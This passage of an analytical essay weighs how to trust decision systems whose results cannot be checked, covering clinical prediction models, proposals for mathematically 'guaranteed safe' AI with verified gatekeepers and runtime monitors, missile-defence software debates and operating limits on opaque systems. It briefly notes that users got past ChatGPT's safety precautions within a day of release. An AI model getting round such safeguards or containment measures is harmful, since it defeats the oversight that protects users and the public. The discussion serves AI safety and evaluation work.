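A system that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across independent evaluations. Some of that spread comes from differences in method. The 0.47, slightly worse than chance, came from a study that excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. But hospitals differ even when researchers use the same method. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases.

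The usual reply is that each hospital should test the system on its own patients. An Epic spokesperson told the health-technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that this is consistent with the company's guidance to customers. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. It ran the model for over five months without showing clinicians the scores, and collected results from 198,494 encounters (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

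Few hospitals could match that. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes an editorial that urged health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate such models. A small hospital may have neither the data scientists nor enough sepsis cases for a precise estimate. It has to rely on results from elsewhere, and it needs a reason to think its own patients are similar.

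Updates cause a related problem, and they are the weakest point in London's comparison with drugs. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, so its record keeps growing, but a software company can replace its product every year. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared.

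Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The update was better overall, but 11 of those cancers lost their top score. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist instead of two would have read those examinations. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained a top score and 24 lost one.

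Replaying old cases to check an update takes little work, because the hospital already knows which women had cancer. It shows how the scores change but not how radiologists would respond to them. The sensible policy is probably to replay old cases after every update and run new trials only for large changes, though someone has to decide which changes are large.

### Whom an average hides

Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.89 across all patients, but only 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Most patients in the study went home from the emergency department, and few of those who did had sepsis. They were fairly easy to tell apart from very sick patients, which raised the overall figure. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with the patients it admits.

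An average can also hide unfairness. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm was accurate at the task its designers gave it, but that task used past spending as a proxy for illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

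Defenders of records can reply that Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this by comparing results across groups, without needing an explanation of how the algorithm weighed each patient's details. So the remedy may be to keep a separate record for every group that matters. But someone has to think of each group beforehand, and the group must have enough cases. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in the study by Dutta and colleagues, there was one case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.80 under the definition common in research and 0.04 under the one that public health officials use. Because each AUC depends on a single case, neither is a useful measure of how well the model works for women in labour.

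An explanation can sometimes reveal a harm before it shows up in the results. In an example that London discusses, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care could have turned those patients away.

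London concludes that people should validate a system for the exact decision they want it to make, and that this network had been tested on a different question. He is right that predicting deaths well does not show that a system can allocate beds well. But the obvious way to test that would be to let the network allocate beds and count the deaths. Looking inside a simpler model and noticing that asthma lowered the score would be quicker and would not endanger patients. This is a good reason to want some insight into a system, even if its results are the final test.

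### Reasons owed to patients

Some philosophers object that patients deserve reasons however good the results are. A patient with a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and so refuse treatment, unless the doctor can explain it. A patient choosing between treatments needs more than a machine's ranking, because a ranking by expected years of life suits her only if she values extra years more than comfort.

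The example of lithium answers part of this objection. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still tell a patient how often it helps, what its side effects are and what else he could try. She can also explain that she recommends it to him because his symptoms resemble those of people it has helped. A doctor using an opaque system may be unable to give a reason of this kind, because she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Doctors could partly make up for this by telling patients what outcome the system predicts, how often it is right for people like them and what it leaves out.

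Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable system justifies a doctor in believing its results, but they accept that she must still deliberate about what to do. Even if a system correctly predicts a tumour's growth, for example, she must still consider whether a ninety-year-old patient should have surgery.

The objection is stronger when the decision goes against the person it concerns. If a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that its system is right about 95% of applicants, she will still want to know whether she is among the other 5%, and she needs the bank's reasons to argue that she is.

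### Where no record can be formed

All of these replies require somebody to count successes and failures, which nobody can do for the applicant ranker while "potential" remains undefined. London would have hospitals discourage using a system for any task on which nobody has validated it. Applied to hiring, that advice and Robbins's ban on evaluative outputs both imply that the employer should not use the ranking.

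For decisions that people could check only in principle, requiring a good record is stricter than Robbins's rule. A missile-warning computer satisfies his rule but has no record of recognising a real attack, and it could get one only if an attack happened. Computational reliabilists could point to robustness tests and expert opinion instead, but the experts have never seen the computer respond to a real attack.

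## The view that dangerous systems need mathematical proof

People can learn from a record of results only if they survive the failures in it. Researchers could stop the beta-carotene trial when they saw more participants dying. Stopping a system after its first serious failure would be too late if that failure started a war or an epidemic. Some researchers conclude that people should not switch on such a system without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

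The case for proof starts from a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he acknowledged an exception in the same essay. If a function has a finite number of possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. But this soon becomes impractical. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. The alternative is to prove programs correct mathematically, a practice almost as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948.

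Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, add that advanced AI has to withstand people who search for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI developers to follow bridge builders. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This example supports having a theory more than it supports formal proof, since bridge engineers also test their materials and add generous safety margins.

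### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, and produces a certificate that other people can inspect.

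One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA. The easiest specification to prove is that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. The proof would require almost no biology, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. A more ambitious specification would limit the risk that anything the machine makes could be used to harm people. The world model would then have to relate molecular structure to disease, which nobody can yet do in general.

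The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. It should include probabilities for uncertain effects where modellers can estimate them. Where they can't, as is often true of human behaviour, the model can list a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must confirm that the system is safe for each of them. A self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian at the kerb to stand still, walk or run, without assigning a probability to each. The set must be wide enough to cover what people actually do, but not so wide that no moving car could pass.

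The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Passing a standard set of tests is level 2. The lowest level that gives a strong guarantee is 8, where developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not examined. At level 9 they have an upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof may show to be zero relative to the world model.

The specification may be the hardest component to get right. "Harm" is vague, and the paper warns that a simple stand-in for it may no longer match real harm once a powerful system optimises for the stand-in. One proposal is to write the specification in logic but let neural networks supply the meaning of concepts that people can't define. This would bring back the problem Robbins raised, because a network's classification of something as harmful is an evaluative output, and the proof would depend on it.

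The year before, two of the paper's contributors had made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*). They would require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. People would not have to understand the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro also distinguish between such AI turning out to be safe and humanity having very good reason to be confident that it is. This resembles the practical argument for Robbins's rule, which is that an excellent machine is no use to a buyer who can't tell that it is excellent. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, accept that there may be other routes to a guarantee, and they want developers to keep testing as well.

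### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by David Dalrymple, with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods for providing such guarantees.

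ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

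The programme is due to end in 2027 and now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce software with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The thesis cites an earlier US programme whose verified software withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. In September 2026 ARIA opened a further call for software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties. A separate team will attack each finished system. This is sensible because a proof covers only the threats its writers have stated.

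ARIA has moved from trying to contain dangerous AI using mathematical proof to protecting the software that such AI might attack. Its reasons were the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so the change is weak evidence about whether the original plan was technically feasible. But it does show a practical weakness in requiring proof, because the requirement protects people only if everyone able to build a dangerous system complies.

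### Proofs that nobody reads

The classic objections to proving programs correct are much older than this programme. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the first of them in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), arguing that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because it has a written proof. They show the proof to colleagues, who look for gaps, restate the argument in their own words and use the result in their own work. People come to trust the theorem as it survives this process, which can be slow. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

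A proof that a program meets its specification is usually long and dull, and hardly anyone wants to read it or build on it. De Millo and colleagues saw little reason to trust a program because of a proof that nobody had examined.

They had practical objections too. Specifications for real programs are complicated, real programs keep changing, and success with small algorithms gives little reason to expect success with large systems. They imagined a programmer who submits 20,000 lines to an automatic verifier and gets the answer "NOT VERIFIED". He changes the program and gets the same answer. They thought he would always get that answer, because every program of that size has faults.

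*Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, complained that the article had offered a choice between engineering with no verification and a view of verification held only by its most naive advocates, though it conceded that there had been quite a few of them. A better reply is that a machine can check a proof line by line, however tedious the work. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Many people can read that code and use the checker in their own work, so it receives the scrutiny that each separate proof lacks. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem itself.

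Machine checking therefore largely answers the objection that proofs go unread. It also helps when programs change, because a machine can recheck the proof after every change, although somebody has to repair the proof first. ARIA is betting that AI can make those repairs cheaply. A later section discusses how large a program such proofs can cover.

Ammann accepts that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. A few hundred lines of specification are much easier to read than a million lines of proof. But a proof checker would have approved the program for the circular lawns, because that program did exactly what the customer's mistaken order specified.

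### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea confuses an algorithm with a program running on a computer. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but a running program is a physical process, and people learn how physical processes behave by observing them. The proof about odd numbers, for example, shows that the first seven add up to 49, but it cannot show that a particular chip will add them correctly, since a chip with a damaged circuit might return 48. Fetzer concluded that no completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is possible, even in theory.

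Many computer scientists were furious. A joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, which had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. Decades later, Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true whatever the program does, then every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This is correct, but such a specification offers no protection because it doesn't rule out any behavior.

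The joint letter is a good defence of verification as ordinary engineering. It is less useful to people who want proof because they can't tolerate even one failure. They are asking for something close to the absolute guarantee that the letter's signatories disowned. The gap between program and machine also matters in practice, since Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One such weakness is that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row.

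Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the hardware. Engineers would start with simple chips and sensors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering, and then combine them into larger systems. This would narrow Fetzer's gap, though the proofs would still depend on the factory having made each chip as designed and on the physics being right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that such a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

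Their reply seems adequate, because few people expect a theory of quantum gravity to change how memory chips behave. Manufacturing faults are a more realistic danger, and engineers can reduce it by testing chips and running several in parallel. Fetzer's objection therefore rules out certainty but not very high reliability, which has to come partly from tests.

### Models and the world

In 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. According to *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996), this was one of the failures that troubled the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith argued that people could not sleep more easily even if somebody proved such systems correct.

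Smith argues that programmers work from a model of the world that leaves most of the world out, and that the specification is written in terms of the same model. A proof can show that the program agrees with the specification, but it can't show that the model agrees with the world, because the world is not a mathematical object. If the designers' model of the sky had contained missiles, aircraft and satellites but no moon, they could have proved that their program handled everything in the model perfectly, and the moon would still have set off the alarm. This objection is more fundamental than Fetzer's because it applies even when the hardware is flawless.

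Dalrymple and colleagues reply to objections of this kind, among other things, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then read the assumptions and dispute them. An astronomer who saw a list of the objects expected to reflect radar might have asked about the moon, though a missing item is harder to notice than a wrong one. Testing in real conditions can reveal an omission that nobody has noticed. A month's trial under the real sky would probably have exposed this one, but a proof based on the faulty model could not have.

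They also propose to quantify the model's unreliability. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. The real probability may be higher, since many model errors do no harm.

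The formula is sound, but somebody has to supply a value for ε. For a car on familiar roads, engineers could compare the model's predictions with millions of observations, and the guarantee would then depend partly on a record of results. They have no such data for events the modellers never thought of. The designers who failed to account for the moon would presumably have given their model a very small ε. Quantifying uncertainty therefore answers Smith where people can measure how often a model fails, but it does little about the unforeseen events that worried him.

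Another reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that the world is predictable enough to model accurately. But people still might not be able to read or check such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. An AI might also be very good at predicting the things its plan depends on but bad at predicting the plan's side effects.

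Their most practical suggestion is to keep checking the model while the system is running. If observations stop matching the model's predictions, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Developers can also limit a guarantee to a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or stop. Smith could accept all of this, because it assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong. But it works only if the backup can take a safe action, such as pulling over a self-driving car. A missile-warning computer that detects an echo unlike anything in its model can only refer the question to people, who may have a few minutes to decide.

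## The view that systems nobody can fully check may be used within limits

In the 1980s the United States planned a missile defence that would have left people almost no time to question a computer's judgement. President Reagan had called in 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Borning (1987) explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the system would have had to attack them within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. A study for the Pentagon estimated that the system would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

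Computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust such a program without trying it in a war. People who favour operating limits think this depends partly on what the program has the power to do and what happens when it is wrong.

### Parnas and McCarthy on missile defence

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised SDI on its computing, because he thought nobody could ever have good reason to trust SDI's software. He did not object to weapons research and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

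Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argues that programs become reliable because people use them and fix what goes wrong. The US military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs. Even small changes to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, and faults still appeared in combat. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, only a nuclear war would test the whole system realistically, and the war would be over before programmers could correct a fault. They also didn't know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, or which of their own sensors would survive an attack. They therefore could not write a specification they trusted, so proving that the program met its specification would be of little use.

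John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, drafted several replies that summer. *Computing for SDI* (1985) accepts that it is hard to make a big program reliable when nobody can test it in every situation, but argues that no law of computer science rules it out. McCarthy wrote that programmers could build simulations more demanding than the real world was likely to be, and could prove parts of the program correct. Many programs, he noted, already had parts for handling emergencies too dangerous to stage, and AT&T's telephone switching software worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The draft puts the length of the AT&T software at about 10 million instructions, while his *Statement on SDI* (1985) puts it at close to 50 million lines.

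The telephone example is weaker than it looks because callers don't design their calls to confuse the network, and someone whose call fails can dial again. Simulations have the same weakness as the world models used in proofs. As Borning notes, designers test for the circumstances they expect, so a simulation would probably omit a decoy they had not imagined.

Parnas had generalised from experience with other software, and McCarthy was right that this did not establish a law. Parnas sometimes overstated his case by saying that such systems could not be built. His more careful conclusion was that nobody could be confident of having built one successfully, which is consistent with McCarthy's claim that a reliable program is possible.

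McCarthy's best point was that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to deter an attack. Soviet planners could not rehearse a nuclear war either, and he noted that their methods of getting past the defence would depend on programs that were also hard to debug. How good the software had to be therefore depended on its purpose. If the United States had given up its own missiles and relied on the shield, one warhead that got through could have destroyed a city. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* contrasts this with the Second World War, when air defences with a 10% success rate could deter bombers. If the United States had kept its missiles, even an unreliable shield might have helped, provided nobody took greater risks because of it.

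Parnas's argument is convincing against the first use but much less so against the second. The United States never built the planned system, so experience didn't settle the matter.

### The false alarm of June 1980

A simple fault in the existing American warning system had already caused alarm. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command near Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, the command that ran the warning system, and learned that it had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Screens at the Pentagon began to show submarine-launched missiles as well.

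About 100 bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers at the three command posts conferred. They doubted that an attack was under way because NORAD itself had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different information. The alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds.

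According to Borning, the cause was a single failed chip in a communications computer. To test its lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced the zero with random digits. The designers had left out the standard checks that would have caught such an error. NORAD kept the equipment running in the same configuration to see whether the fault would recur. It did three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

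The episode supports Parnas, since a system in daily use contained a basic design mistake that its operators had missed. But it also supports the case for use within limits, because the computer could only warn people, who had a separate source of information and enough time to consult it. Borning thinks the United States came nowhere near launching its missiles.

He also thinks the same alarm would have been more dangerous during a crisis. Officers who expected an attack would have been less ready to blame a computer, and Soviet commanders who saw American bombers preparing to fly might have raised their own alert. So requiring a person to make the final decision is enough only if that person has time, independent evidence and a willingness to conclude that the machine is wrong.

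### Golden Dome

The dispute has partly returned with Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is developing. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that the shield's command system must make decisions without human input because massed missile attacks would leave too little time for it (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

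The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, prefers to adjust the level of automation to the threat. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports him saying that people can take part in every decision in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. In the 1980s, SDI's director similarly suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning objected that a crisis is the worst possible time for the system to activate by accident.

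DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June 2026, were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Officials plan bigger tests if Congress provides the money. Such tests can find many faults, but they can't reproduce a large attack by an enemy that has kept its decoys secret. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* describes the first stage, due by 2028, as protection against a "rogue nation" or an attack aimed at the country's leadership. A defence against a few missiles should be easier to rehearse than one against hundreds.

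Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* quotes a critic who complains that the Pentagon has gutted the office that would have overseen Golden Dome's tests and has exempted the programme from its usual "fly before you buy" rules. When a senator asked about the office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the concerns behind the cuts were not specific to Golden Dome, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 25*.

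Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think the government has neglected the question of who decides when the threat has accelerated and which targets the system may engage on its own. They want the government to write the rules for these decisions in advance and practise using them, with Israel's public warning system as a model. A radar detection there can trigger a warning within seconds without anyone's approval, under rules that officials have rehearsed against thousands of real launches.

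The American case is more demanding than the Israeli one. Israel has a long record of real attacks to learn from, and a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors have no comparable record, and firing them by mistake could alarm another nuclear power. The Parnas–McCarthy dispute was about whether the software could be trusted at all, whereas Golden Dome's planners mostly assume they will build such software and are arguing about how much authority to give it.

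### What refusing costs, and what an error costs

When people refuse to give a decision to a machine, a person usually makes it instead, perhaps slowly or badly, and sometimes nobody does. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, discusses Elon Musk's charge that critics of driverless cars are "killing people" by delaying a technology that will save lives. The charge assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers or soon will be, which the critics doubt. But Musk is right that delay can also kill people, and a rule that counts only the people harmed by machines will reject machines too often.

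How much uncertainty people should accept depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether they could undo it. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's card can unfreeze it and pay her costs, but a demolition firm that knocks down the wrong house can't restore what was inside. People who notice and correct reversible errors also learn how the system fails.

Reversibility can be hard to judge, though, as a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin shows. He suggested that if satellites detected an attack, the United States could launch about 50 unarmed missiles and send a coded command to arm them in flight. If the warning proved false, the Americans could withhold the command. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might retaliate. The Soviets would have no way of knowing that the Americans could still reverse the error by leaving the missiles unarmed.

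Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposed a safer limit, under which nobody would have authority to strike back until 24 hours after an attack. Officers would have a day to discover that a chip had failed, even though the warning computers would be no more reliable. But Borning notes that the command system might not survive long enough to issue the order.

Time is therefore one of the most useful things a limit can provide. Missile defence allows very little time, so the case for limits is weaker there than for a bank, which can usually wait a day.

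### Whether people are any easier to evaluate

Defenders of automation often say that critics hold machines to a standard that no person meets. Recruiters, for example, can't prove that they recognise potential, and most employers never ask them to. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues make this argument about explanations. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and they worry that regulators overestimate how well people can explain themselves and so expect more of machines. They think a machine should justify its decisions as people normally do to each other, by giving reasons and goals, and should not have to explain its inner workings.

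This is a good reply to someone who rejects a machine merely because it is opaque, but it doesn't show that the machine works. It also doesn't show which standard is right, since an employer could instead remove the double standard by asking recruiters for better evidence.

In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with "mechanical" predictions, which apply a fixed procedure such as a statistical formula. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The mechanical predictions were still more accurate when the experts had more experience, and their advantage was larger when the experts had information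 from clinical interviews.

These figures justify comparing a machine with the people it would replace, not with an ideal judge. But studies of accuracy compare predictions with outcomes, so they can't show who does better when there are no outcomes. People who do worse than machines where outcomes can be checked may not do worse elsewhere, because a statistical formula usually gets its advantage by learning from recorded outcomes. Without them, developers may have to train the machine on past human judgements, and it could then repeat the experts' mistakes.

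Missile warning shows that human procedures can be as untested as software. When Borning wrote in 1987, American officers had never called the highest level of emergency conference, which would bring in the president. He also retells a journalist's account of asking the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon. Nothing happened when the general picked it up, and he later said he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

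Critics of the comparison reply that people can at least answer questions. Unlike the failed chip, the officers in June 1980 could ask each other what they were seeing, and they noticed that the numbers made no sense. However, people may stop asking questions once a machine seems to work. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. An official inquiry cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

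People can also be held responsible, which gives them a reason to take care and gives their victims someone to sue or complain to. A machine can't be punished, but the people who chose it can. That is fair only if they could have found out what it was for and where it was safe to use. Otherwise the maker can blame the user for misusing it, and the user can blame the maker for not explaining what counted as misuse.

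A further objection is that organizations using the same system all make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance rises to 1 in 5, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

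Human recruiters often share the same prejudices, so their errors aren't independent either. The maker of a shared program can also correct a mistake once for every customer, if somebody finds it and the customers install the update. The objection therefore supports limiting how many organisations depend on one system, especially when nobody can measure how often it is wrong, but it doesn't show that each organisation would do better with human recruiters.

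### Envelopment

Robbins gives the most developed account of operating limits as a moral condition. He borrows the term "envelope" from robotics, where it means the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had used the idea to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because it operates inside a closed box. A humanoid robot washing dishes in a kitchen would have to cope with children, broken glass and perhaps a tablet computer that looked like a plate.

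Floridi was describing what makes machines effective. Robbins argues that an envelope also makes an opaque machine acceptable, so long as its function is an ethical one. To design the envelope, he thinks people need to know five things:

- the training data, including whom or what they leave out;
- the inputs the machine can receive;
- its function, meaning what people are supposed to use it for;
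- its possible outputs, including every action it can take;
- its boundaries, meaning the physical or virtual setting in which it will operate.

One example is a program that classifies moles as malignant or not from a picture. If doctors know that developers trained it mostly on fair-skinned patients, they can test it on patients with darker skin before using it for them, or not use it for them at all. They can do this without knowing how the program recognises cancer.

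Strict limits on one of the five items can make up for loose limits on another. A program that plays Go can receive any arrangement of the board because its only output is a legal move. A machine that fires bullets may be acceptable inside a bulletproof room. Robbins worries most about machines that combine unlimited inputs with dangerous outputs, and his main example is the driverless car. Giving it a proper envelope might mean closing roads to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. He accepts that such an envelope could be unethical, and he concludes that a machine whose envelope is too hard to build should not be used.

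That conclusion seems too strict. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis only within chosen areas of certain cities. The cars' inputs are still practically unlimited, since anything might run into the road, but the company can choose the streets and study what happens there. Partial limits can reduce harm and make evidence easier to collect, even if they can't exclude every surprise.

Robbins also accepted that his requirements would exclude general-purpose AI, which he thought in 2019 was still far off. Language models now take almost any text as input and serve many purposes, so excluding them would mean giving up a lot. It may be better to envelop each use. An insurer could use a language model only to sort incoming letters into six trays, with staff reading every letter. The model would still be general, but the worst it could do there is put a letter in the wrong tray.

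### Setting limits without knowing how well a system works

An organization can limit a system's harm without knowing how often the system is wrong, by capping the number of decisions it makes and the loss each one can cause. Suppose a bank wants to try a lending program that nobody has evaluated. It lets the program lend up to £500 each to at most 200 customers. Even if no borrower repays, the bank loses no more than £100,000 in principal.

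A limit covers only the harms that somebody has thought to count. The bank's limit doesn't protect people whom the program wrongly refuses, or borrowers who take on debts they can't afford. One output from a missile-warning computer might start a war, so a limit there would have to apply to what an output can cause rather than to the number of outputs.

Limits also have to hold in practice. Patriot's designers assumed that crews would run it for a few hours at a time, but crews ran it for days during the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this allowed a timing error to build up that had never appeared when the computer restarted every few hours. On 25 February, a Patriot battery missed an Iraqi missile, and the missile killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran. If the designers' assumption had been a firm operating limit, the crews could have restarted the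 computer in time. Engineers can use a runtime monitor to enforce some limits automatically, and a safety case to set out the evidence that the limits are sufficient.

Containing the harm doesn't give anyone a reason to use the system. Robbins says that an enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its job, and that using one without knowing how successful it is would be unethical outside a testing environment. The bank's 200 loans can be such a test, because after a year the bank will know who repaid. It can then raise the limits or stop, depending on the results.

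This works for decisions that are uncheckable only because nobody has yet gathered the evidence. When decisions are uncheckable in principle, a trial can reveal complaints, costs and unfair patterns, but it can't show that the decisions were good. The limits would have to stay tight permanently, and people would need some other reason to use the machine, such as saving time.

An employer could use the applicant ranker on those terms by letting it choose only the order in which recruiters read the 200 applications, and requiring the recruiters to read them all. A bad ranking would then do little harm. But the employer has to make sure the recruiters keep reading, because if they stop after the fortieth application, the program has in effect rejected the other 160.

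## Which decisions leave no outcome to check

Reading all 200 applications takes time, so the employer might prefer to check whether the ranking is good. Whether the employer can do that depends on why the evidence is missing. The table lists five common reasons.

| Why there is no outcome to check | Example | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| People have no agreed standard | Ranking applicants by "potential" | In principle, until somebody defines the standard |
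| Nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken | Jailing a defendant who might have returned to court | In principle for one defendant, in practice for a policy |
| The decision alters what it predicts | Tutoring a pupil whom a program expects to drop out | In principle for one pupil, in practice for a policy |
| The outcome comes too late | Burying waste that must stay put for a thousand years | In practice |
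| Nobody knows the answer the program is supposed to find | Finding the shortest route through a huge road network | In practice |

A court can't both jail and release the same defendant, but it may be able to learn which of two policies for deciding whom to jail works better across a thousand defendants. The same distinction between one person and a policy applies in hiring.

More data won't help if people lack an agreed standard. They have to decide what the output is supposed to mean, which is often difficult for evaluative outputs such as "suspicious".

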